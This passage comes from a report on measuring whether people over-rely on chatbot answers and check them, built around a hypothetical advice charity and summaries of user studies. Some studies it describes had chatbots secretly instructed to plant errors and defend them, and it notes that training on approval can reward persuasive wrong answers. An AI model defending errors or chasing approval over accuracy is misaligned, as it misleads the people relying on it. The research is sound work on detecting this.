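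To test for this, the charity would need to seed errors that follow a pattern, because people can't learn a wrong rule from random ones. For example, the chatbot could consistently treat a lodger's income as the caller's own. Volunteers who had used this version and volunteers who had used an accurate one would then answer new questions about lodgers without the chatbot. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second made the lodger mistake, the carry-over would be 20 percentage points. The comparison should count only that mistake, because total errors could also differ if one group were tired or out of practice.

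A second test a week later would show whether the mistake lasts, but it would leave volunteers with a false belief in the meantime. The charity should keep them off real calls about lodgers until they have been corrected. It could correct a random half of them before the second test, to see whether telling people about an error is enough to remove it.

### Biases in raters

A user may do well by accepting every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but a rater who does the same is useless because her approval contains no information about any particular answer. A rater's job is to provide evidence independent of the model, so deferring to it is a fault even when the same deference would be reasonable in a user.

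Ibrahim and colleagues report a preference for confident answers, and raters may also prefer long ones. To measure this, the charity can write a padded version of each answer that makes the same claims, and show the two versions to different raters. The claims must match because raters would be right to prefer a longer answer that added useful facts. The same method works for confidence, with "The limit is 13 weeks" in one version and "I think the limit is 13 weeks" in the other.

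The charity needs a different test for whether raters favour answers that match their own. Raters first answer each question themselves, and the charity then compares how often they approve wrong answers that match theirs with how often they approve wrong answers that don't. A large difference could mean that they favour agreement or that they don't know the subject, and in either case their approval is weak evidence that an answer is accurate. To test whether raters reward a chatbot for agreeing with its user, the charity can keep the chatbot's answer the same and edit the user's message so that it supports the answer in one version and contradicts it in the other.

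When raters compare two answers, the order can affect their choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A when it comes first and 46% prefer it when it comes second. The average, 53%, estimates the preference for A without the effect of order, and showing A first adds 7 points to that. If every rater saw A first, the 60% result would make a small lead look large, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders, to different raters.

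Expert raters can catch mistakes that laypeople can't, but comparing the two groups fairly requires asking them the same questions. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. No rater knew which model had written an answer, and the order of the models was random. The doctors rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. This design can show whether laypeople put more trust in the answers that doctors consider accurate, but not whether they would have spotted an error if asked to look for one.

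Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right. Afolabi and colleagues planned to report the reliability of the group's average rating, and this reliability rises with the number of raters. If individual raters have a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.71. Ten raters who all like long answers will also agree with one another, whether or not those answers are correct.

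The most useful check is to mix known-wrong answers in with the rest, without telling raters which they are, and count how many they approve:

false approval rate = known-wrong answers approved ÷ all known-wrong answers

Suppose a rater approves 14 of 40 known-wrong answers, a false approval rate of 35%, and 85% of known-right answers. With only 40 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the false approval rate runs from about 22% to 50%, so the charity should pool several raters or use more items. Like other seeded errors, the known-wrong answers should be as hard to spot as the model's real mistakes.

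Both rates are necessary to turn approval into an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (share approved − false approval rate) ÷ (approval rate for right answers − false approval rate)

If raters with these rates approve 75% of a chatbot's answers, its estimated accuracy is (75 − 35) ÷ (85 − 35), or 80%. If a new version also gets 75% approval but writes more persuasively, so that raters approve half of its wrong answers, its estimated accuracy is (75 − 50) ÷ (85 − 50), or about 71%. The approval score stays the same, although the new version makes about 43% more mistakes.

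Training a model on human approval can raise the false approval rate, because it rewards whatever makes raters approve an answer, even when the answer is wrong. The charity should therefore collect mistakes from each new version of the chatbot and measure the rate again, instead of reusing the old test items.

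## Measuring whether people check AI answers

When a volunteer at a charity passes on a chatbot's mistake, she may not have checked the answer, she may have checked it and missed the error, or she may have noticed the error and thought it too small to matter. The charity can't tell from her final answer which of these happened, and a reminder to check would help only in the first case.

### Four things to measure

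A study of checking should record whether a person checks, how much effort the check takes, whether the person finds the error and whether they then act on it. Suppose the charity plants 100 wrong answers in the work of its experienced volunteers and 100 in the work of its new ones, with these results.

| | Experienced volunteers | New volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers checked | 50 | 90 |
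| Average time per check | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Errors found | 40 | 45 |
| Errors corrected | 36 | 36 |

Both groups correct 36% of the errors, which is the product of three shares:

share corrected = share checked × share of checks that find the error × share of found errors corrected

Both groups correct 36% of the errors, which is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 for the experienced volunteers and 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 for the new ones. The experienced volunteers are good at checking but don't do it often enough, while the new ones check nearly everything but miss half of the errors in what they check. Counting only corrected errors would hide this difference, and counting only checks would make the new volunteers look better.

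The charity should also record how often volunteers check right answers. Volunteers who check half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones are choosing well which answers to check. If they check half of both, they are no better than chance at picking out the wrong ones.

People who notice an error in an AI answer don't always correct it. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work, and six reported accepting inaccuracies without looking further. One saw that a summary said "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v", and let it stand because the difference didn't affect what she wanted to know. She was probably right to do so, but an evaluator who gives every error the same weight would count her decision as a failure.

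### How to record a check

No single record covers all four quantities, and each can mislead.

| Record | What it can show | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on cited sources | Which sources a person opened | A person can open a page without reading it |
| Searches and other pages visited | Checks made outside the chatbot | A paper handbook or a second phone leaves no trace |
| Time before answering | The most time a check can have taken | The time may have gone on slow reading or a cup of tea |
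| Edits to the AI's text | Whether a person changed anything | Many edits only change the style, and a check that confirms the answer produces none |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looked | Looking at a source differs from comparing it with the answer |
| Thinking aloud | Why a person did or didn't check | People don't voice quick decisions, and talking may change what they do |
| Seeded-error detection | Whether a person caught a known mistake | A person may reject a wrong answer for a bad reason |

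Click logs are especially likely to miss checks by experts, who can check from memory. The researcher who spotted "GPT-4" had looked at the paper before, so she checked the summary against what she remembered, without opening anything. To count such checks, the charity could ask volunteers, after a random fifth of their answers, whether they looked the answer up, already knew it or accepted it from the chatbot without checking.

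A log may also show someone consulting a source even though the check failed. One of the academics searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found a match only after deleting the word "theory". Similar searches failed for others because the model had reworded the source. Another academic discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Time and gaze are hard to interpret without other evidence, as Rejc's eye-tracking results showed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* counts three seconds without any input as "idleness", but the user could be reading carefully or not paying attention.

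Asking participants to think aloud can supply the missing reasons, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that it did not capture most of the fast decisions not to check. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* dropped the method after a pilot in which unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found that talking added to the mental work.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, examines which features of AI search answers about the 2024 European elections make people intend to verify them. A study of intentions can help designers decide what to test next, but it can't show how many people would open a source with a caller waiting.

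For most purposes, the charity should log which pages volunteers visit, put deliberate errors in some answers, and ask volunteers who reject an answer to mark the part they think is wrong. The log shows whether they checked, and the mark shows whether they found the error.

### What academics did when nobody mentioned checking

Visani Scozzi and colleagues told participants that the study was about information-seeking, without mentioning verification. The participants, 11 PhD students and 5 postdoctoral researchers, spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model. They shared their screens, talked as they worked and then gave a short interview.

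What participants checked depended on the task. Those looking for literature checked sources closely, while two of the three who wanted ideas for a research proposal did not check sources at all. When participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the points that surprised them. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, even though they were less able to spot mistakes in those from memory.

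A successful check could also discourage people from checking again. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotations, looked one up, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and didn't check the next two. Finding one quotation in the source is weak evidence that the next is accurate, particularly when the model had combined parts of two sentences to make it.

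Six participants said they put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. The session lasted only half an hour, so the researchers couldn't see whether they checked later, and they warn that this is "a moment which may never come". Evaluators will therefore miss some real checks if they stop recording when the chat ends, and will count some that never happen if they rely on people's plans. The charity could avoid both errors by recording until its volunteers have replied to the caller, since any check after that comes too late.

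The study gives a good account of why people skip checks and how checks go wrong. But it had no answer key and only 16 participants, so it can't show what share of errors people find.

### Signs of overreliance in activity logs

By contrast, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* recorded much about participants' behaviour but little about their reasons. Its 77 participants, recruited at two universities, ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Each task had a 15-minute limit. Hidden instructions made the GPT-4-based chatbot include plausible mistakes and defend them if challenged. The researchers planted 11 mistakes in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and measured overreliance by the share that remained in each participant's work. For the survival task, they compared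 participants' scores with and without the chatbot.

A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the logs into short windows, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low. They describe five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
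| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Steady scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Survival | A look at its answer before ranking each item | One look, then the rest of the ranking done alone |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at particular words |
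| Pausing before a new prompt | Survival | A long pause, then a follow-up question | Pattern absent |

The last pattern is the most useful for designing a measure of checking. These participants raised their doubts with the chatbot, and one pointed out that there is no air on the moon. Several eventually accepted its answer, and one reported that "it convinced me". Pauses and follow-up questions look like scrutiny in a log, but questioning a chatbot that defends its mistakes isn't verification, which requires an outside source.

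The way the score is calculated partly produces the copying pattern. Someone who pastes four paragraphs of travel advice with eight planted mistakes scores 40%, and someone who pastes two paragraphs with four mistakes scores 20%, even if neither checked anything. A participant who never asked about museums can't retain a false admission price, so a low score doesn't prove that they detected any mistakes. Dividing the number of mistakes each participant retained by the number they saw would be fairer.

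The logs also contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. A new window began every second, so one person's 15-minute task could produce nearly 900 overlapping windows, all with the same overreliance score. One group of windows with high overreliance came from only seven people. The researchers say they have too little data for a predictive model, and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. The charity could reasonably use such patterns to choose which conversations to review, but not to grade its volunteers.

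### Checking with a search engine one click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers against outside sources. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the address of each page they visited, but not what they did there.

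Participants still relied too much on wrong answers and too little on right ones. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, and whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer. If the charity's volunteers differ in the same way, its study needs more people rather than more questions per person.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, drive the decision to check. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so lower trust may be partly an effect of checking. Those who checked could have found some of the chatbot's three mistakes and trusted it less.

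The experiment probably overstates how often people check. The search button prompted participants to check, and they knew the extension was recording them. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, and anyone who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and used neither the chatbot nor an outside source. These exclusions sensibly remove people who weren't trying, but they also remove some who never check.

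Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, whereas those who visited ordinary websites were not. This is weak evidence that a second chatbot is the better check. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search was likely to turn up the same mistake. Participants also chose their own tools, and those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways.

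A check can even strengthen a false belief. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, participants were given authoritative links alongside ChatGPT's statements on health, but many still believed two deliberately false statements. Researchers who count checks as successes would miss both problems.

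The answer key can also go out of date. When participants were asked which country had the largest forested area per person, the correct answer was Suriname, but the sources later listed Guyana. The charity should record the date its specialists approved each answer, especially around the annual change in benefit rates.

### How often people open cited sources

The chatbot in this experiment always supplied links, but they made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. An evaluator who logged only clicks on the chatbot's citations would have missed almost all the checks on ordinary websites. The figure is weak evidence of how often people open citations when there is no search button beside the answer, and none of the studies here measured this in everyday use.

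The charity could find its own rate from the chatbot's logs, but it would have to say what the rate is a share of. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,500 answers in a month, each with three links, and 12 of the 40 volunteers click a total of 90 links in 60 answers. The charity could then report that volunteers opened 2% of links, that they opened a source for 4% of answers, or that 30% of volunteers opened at least one source. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could get the wrong idea.

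A low rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. If the chatbot quotes the relevant line of the handbook beside its answer, and the quotation is real, volunteers may have no reason to click. They may also already know the answer, or the question may be trivial. The charity can learn more from the rate on seeded errors that volunteers could easily have found by opening the source.

### Offering a check and requiring one

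In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a verification button changes what people believe. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

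The study also varied how participants could verify the answer, according to McVerry's (2026) article for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. One version offered no verification, and another showed only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had a button people could click to see whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth required them to click it before continuing. Combined with two conversational styles, these four versions made eight groups.

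People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even though it was wrong. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of the people given an optional button used it, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

The study presumably assigned participants to the eight groups at random, so comparing the groups can show the effects of the conversational style, of displaying an icon, of offering a button and of requiring people to use it. The comparison between people who clicked the optional button and people who ignored it is not randomised, because participants chose whether to click. Those who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

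Suppose, for example, that people without a button rate the assistant's credibility at 5.0 out of 7. In the optional group, the half who click rate it at 4.0 and the half who don't rate it at 5.4, a difference of 1.4 points. The group's average is 4.7, so offering the button lowered credibility by 0.3 points. If the button affects only those who click it, its effect on them is about 0.6 points, less than half the 1.4-point difference.

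Requiring one group to click makes it possible to measure two of the four quantities separately. That group shows the effect of checking when everyone does it, while the optional group shows how many people check unprompted. The charity could do the same by requiring a random half of its volunteers to look up every answer. Their catch rate would show how well checking works, without being skewed by volunteers choosing which answers to check.

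Participants could check with one click on a purpose-built button, which takes far less effort than searching a handbook, so nearly half is probably a generous estimate of how many people would search one. The assistant also gave only false information, so the results can't show whether verification made people better at telling true claims from false ones or more suspicious of everything.

### When a check is worth the effort

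People may skip checking an AI's answer because the effort outweighs what they expect to gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to explain why earlier studies found that AI explanations did little to reduce overreliance. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. Explanations should help only when the task is hard and they make checking much easier.

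Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, people who saw no highlighted path accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had predicted it would help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares.

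The next two experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than the highlighted path, and no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only three wrong suggestions.

In the fourth experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people followed wrong advice less often when they received payment and feedback.

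The fifth study measured effort by how many credits people would give up to avoid it. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for 50. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it was lower, and if they refused it, the next offer was higher. After five choices, the offer came close to the point where the person had no preference between the two options. Someone who ended at 70 credits was willing to give up 30 for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The charity could use the same procedure to measure how unpleasant volunteers find a handbook check, which it couldn't learn by timing them.

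The results support the theory, with some caveats. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-directions and blue-path groups separately and compared them with people from the earlier experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to the explanations being compared. They also inferred checking from whether people accepted wrong suggestions. A path that turns blue makes checking quicker and also makes the error almost impossible to miss, and these results can't separate the two effects. Unlike the blue path, a language model's explanation doesn't normally reveal its own mistake. For example, a paragraph defending an out-of-date savings limit can read as well as one defending the current limit.

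The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the time an uncaught error costs and c the time a check takes. Checking saves time on average if

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error takes 60 minutes to fix. Checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 4 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 8.3%. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves 4.8 minutes of fixing on average, slightly more than the 4 minutes it takes. At 5%, it saves only 2.4 minutes, so a volunteer who checks every answer loses 1.6 minutes per answer on average.

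A volunteer decides whether to check an answer based on the error rate she expects, which may differ from the real one. If she skips checks because she thinks the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time when the true rate is 10%, she needs better information. If she is right about the 5%, the charity would have to make checking quicker. A link to the exact handbook line would lower the threshold for checking to about 2.1% if it cut the check to 1 minute.

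She also doesn't have to treat all answers alike. Suppose the chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and 3 of those errors are among the 10 answers about rules that changed this year. The table shows the time lost under three policies.

| Policy for 100 answers | Time spent checking | Time lost to uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Check everything | 400 minutes | 60 minutes | 460 minutes |
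| Check the 10 answers about changed rules | 40 minutes | 156 minutes | 196 minutes |

Checking AI answers selectively is the best policy, and checking all of them is the worst. A study that rewards volunteers for the number of checks they make would therefore encourage them to check too much.

If a check also leads the volunteer to replace 2% of right answers with wrong ones, the threshold rises from 8.3% to about 10.6%, so checking is no longer worthwhile at an error rate of 10%.

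The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile changes far more if someone else bears the loss. The volunteer spends 4 minutes checking, but the caller may lose a month's rent if an error gets through. If the charity values that loss at 600 minutes of its time, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.8%. A volunteer who skips the check when the error rate is 5% may be using her own time sensibly but still letting callers down.

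### Whether better models make overreliance unimportant

Overreliance could still matter even if models make fewer mistakes, because people may check less when errors are rarer. The example shows how this could happen if volunteers check everything when checking saves them time and nothing when it doesn't.

| Chatbot's error rate | Answers checked | Errors reaching callers, per 100 answers | Total time lost |
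|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 2 | 520 minutes |
| 5% | None | 5 | 300 minutes |
| 1% | None | 1 | 60 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the total time lost falls by more than a third, but callers receive more than twice as many wrong answers. The volunteers get the benefit because they no longer spend time checking. Callers do better than they did with the worse chatbot and the careful volunteers only when the error rate drops below 2%.

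Real people are unlikely to switch so abruptly. The bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment changed much less than the error rate did. The outcome depends on how many errors people were catching in the first place:

errors reaching callers = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If volunteers were catching less than half of the errors, halving the error rate helps callers even if all checking stops. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice 73% of the time, so they avoided only about a quarter of its errors. At that rate, the better model would clearly help callers. A better model is most likely to backfire in workplaces where people now catch most mistakes by checking carefully, and might stop checking if the model improved.

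The other reply, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that the remaining errors will be harder to see. If a check caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold in the example would double to 16.7%, giving people even less reason to check. Yazan and colleagues found something similar when they looked for questions that chatbots get wrong. They planned to use real questions that two models had both failed, but newer models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote five others that were hard in the same way, where several sources each fit only part of the question. A hurried search is a poor check on such errors because it turns up the same confusing sources. This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers deliberately looked for questions of this kind.

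Better models therefore often reduce the harm overreliance does per answer, but overreliance still matters. If the chatbot's error rate halves and volunteers respond by asking it twice as many questions, while catching the same share of its errors, just as many errors will reach callers. If they also start to use it for eviction notices, each error will do more harm. After every update, the charity should measure both the error rate and the share of errors caught, because neither figure alone is enough to estimate how many wrong answers reach callers.

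## Testing whether a change in design improves reliance

The charity is considering adding a label to every chatbot answer, telling volunteers to check the answer against the handbook. To test the label, the charity can show it to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and give both halves the same questions and seeded errors. It also has to decide in advance what would count as an improvement, which is difficult because a label can prevent some mistakes and cause others.

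### Fewer harmful switches, lower accuracy

The volunteer who answered 200 questions accepted 75% of the right advice that would have corrected her (her RAIR) and resisted 40% of the wrong advice that would have misled her (her RSR). Suppose an equally able volunteer answers the same questions with the label.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (RAIR) | 45 of 60 (0.75) | 36 of 60 (0.60) |
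| Keeps a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 14 of 20 (0.70) |
| Harmful switches | 12 | 6 |
| Right advice missed | 15 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 75% |

An evaluator who counted only harmful switches would adopt the label, and one who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be. The chatbot's errors might be missed deadlines, for example, while volunteers' own errors are mostly needless referrals. If following wrong advice costs three times as much as missing right advice, the verdict reverses:

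cost without the label = 3 × 12 + 15 = 51

cost with the label = 3 × 6 + 24 = 42

The label prevents 6 harmful switches and causes 9 missed corrections, so it is worthwhile if a harmful switch is more than 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 times as bad as a missed correction. The charity should agree on how bad a harmful switch is relative to a missed correction before it sees the data. Otherwise it could pick whichever ratio supports the label.

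The same calculation can include time. If one unit of cost is worth 10 minutes of the charity's time, the label saves 90 minutes over 200 questions. Adding 27 seconds to each answer would cancel that saving. The charity should also ask volunteers how demanding each version is, since they may ignore or stop using a tool that annoys them.

Accuracy fell in this example even though the second volunteer was better at telling right advice from wrong. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of that ability, was 0.42 without the label and 0.78 with it. But she was also more reluctant to accept advice, and the criterion, which measures that reluctance, rose from −0.46 to 0.14. With the higher sensitivity and the old criterion, she would have scored about 79%. Revising the label would therefore be worth trying before abandoning it, perhaps by adding how often the chatbot is right.

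A study can easily miss that a warning makes people less likely to accept correct advice. If acceptance of correct advice falls by 4 points and the difference isn't statistically significant, the true fall could still be 10 points. The charity should decide how large a fall it would tolerate, say 5 points, and adopt the label only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

### Explanations and sources

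Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two common features of chatbot answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave the right answer half the time. It sometimes added an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources, or both, and every participant saw every combination. The accuracy and time columns average the results across Theta's right and wrong answers.

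| What Theta showed | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64 seconds |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 79 seconds |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 82 seconds |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The study did not ask people for their own answers first, so these figures include people who would have given the same answer without seeing Theta's. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

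Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a design change should if it helps people tell them apart. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant.

The best combination depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, accuracy would have been 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Sources alone give the highest accuracy only if Theta is right less than about 57% of the time. People might respond differently to a more accurate assistant, but the charity shouldn't assume that the best design in a test where the assistant is right half the time will also be best for a chatbot that is nearly always right.

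People opened at least one source on only 26% of the questions that came with sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, and those who didn't were right 24% of the time. As with Liao and Sundar's optional button, this difference may partly reflect who chose to click. Some participants wrote that links made an answer seem more credible, which would be dangerous if the links were fake or irrelevant. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

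Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's output stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. But if contradictions alert people to errors, making explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate would remove a useful clue. The researchers suggest highlighting contradictions automatically but did not test this.

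### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

In the version of their study published in 2025, Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to receive either ordinary advice from GPT-4o or advice altered in one of three ways. The first alteration added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. The second used red or pink to highlight the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the model's reasoning but withheld its answer.

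The table shows the results for the law school admission questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's initial answer. The last two columns are calculated from group averages, so they are rough.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
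| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Only the disclaimer improved both rates. Highlighting mostly made people more reluctant to accept any advice, and withholding the answer seems to have had some of both effects.

The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than the table suggests. Bo and colleagues judged each change by dividing the rate at which people accepted right advice by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, but this was the only one of 12 such comparisons that was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer did not significantly raise the ratio when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar.

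The ratio can also rise when people just become more cautious. The charity's original volunteer accepts 75% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.25. If her criterion moved to 0 and her sensitivity stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 1.40. Evaluators should therefore publish both acceptance rates with any ratio.

None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy. One likely reason is that only 36% of initial answers to the law school questions were right, so many people who rejected wrong advice kept a different wrong answer. Bo and colleagues still count rejecting the advice in these cases as a correct decision, because following it wouldn't have helped.

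Withholding the answer had a clearer effect on the bean estimates, where participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as acceptance, they accepted 67% of helpful advice, compared with 91% when they were given ordinary advice, and 57% of unhelpful advice, compared with 85%. Their sensitivity hardly changed (0.26, compared with 0.30), so the extra work reduced their acceptance of helpful and unhelpful advice about equally. It also nearly doubled the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the initial answer.

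Participants found advice with any of the three alterations less helpful than ordinary advice. Those who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and said it gave them less confidence. The disclaimer added little time. However, each person saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a permanent notice.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

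The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained only arguments for the answer given. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several other kinds of explanation, including a model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer. They recruited people with a high-school education in science, who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

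| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the summary and the arguments on both sides each led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The full trace produced the same share of correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

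They also claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the full trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

The study is too small to rank the explanations. The largest difference between groups in the share of wrong answers accepted was 11 points. With 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is at least 14 points. Presenting arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

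Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in 57%, although they judged answers no better with the one-sided argument. They accepted 87% of answers when they found a trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A survey asking users which explanation they preferred could therefore lead the charity to choose one that persuades users without helping them judge answers.

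### Expressions of confidence

A chatbot can also signal doubt in its own words. An earlier paper by Kim and others, *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance and Trust* (2024), tested answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Warren and colleagues, it found that these phrases affect reliance and trust, and that people are highly sensitive to the exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), for example, people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's".

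A phrase that reduces reliance helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong. Suppose volunteers accept 90% of the chatbot's plain answers and 20% of those that express doubt. If the chatbot expresses doubt in 40% of its answers at random, volunteers will accept 62% of both right and wrong answers. If it expresses doubt in 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, they will accept 69% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. The charity should therefore measure how often the chatbot expresses doubt about right and wrong answers before it tests the phrases on volunteers.

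Warren and colleagues tested how confidence indicators affect people when the indicators contain no information. They marked responses as high or low confidence regardless of whether the responses were right. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of responses marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong responses, so the indicators raised or lowered people's ratings whether or not the responses were right.

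These results can't show how much an informative indicator would help. The study also measured participants' opinions, not whether they would act on the responses. However, a high-confidence indicator could backfire. After participants learned whether the response was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence and 0.41 if they had seen low confidence.

### Making people think first

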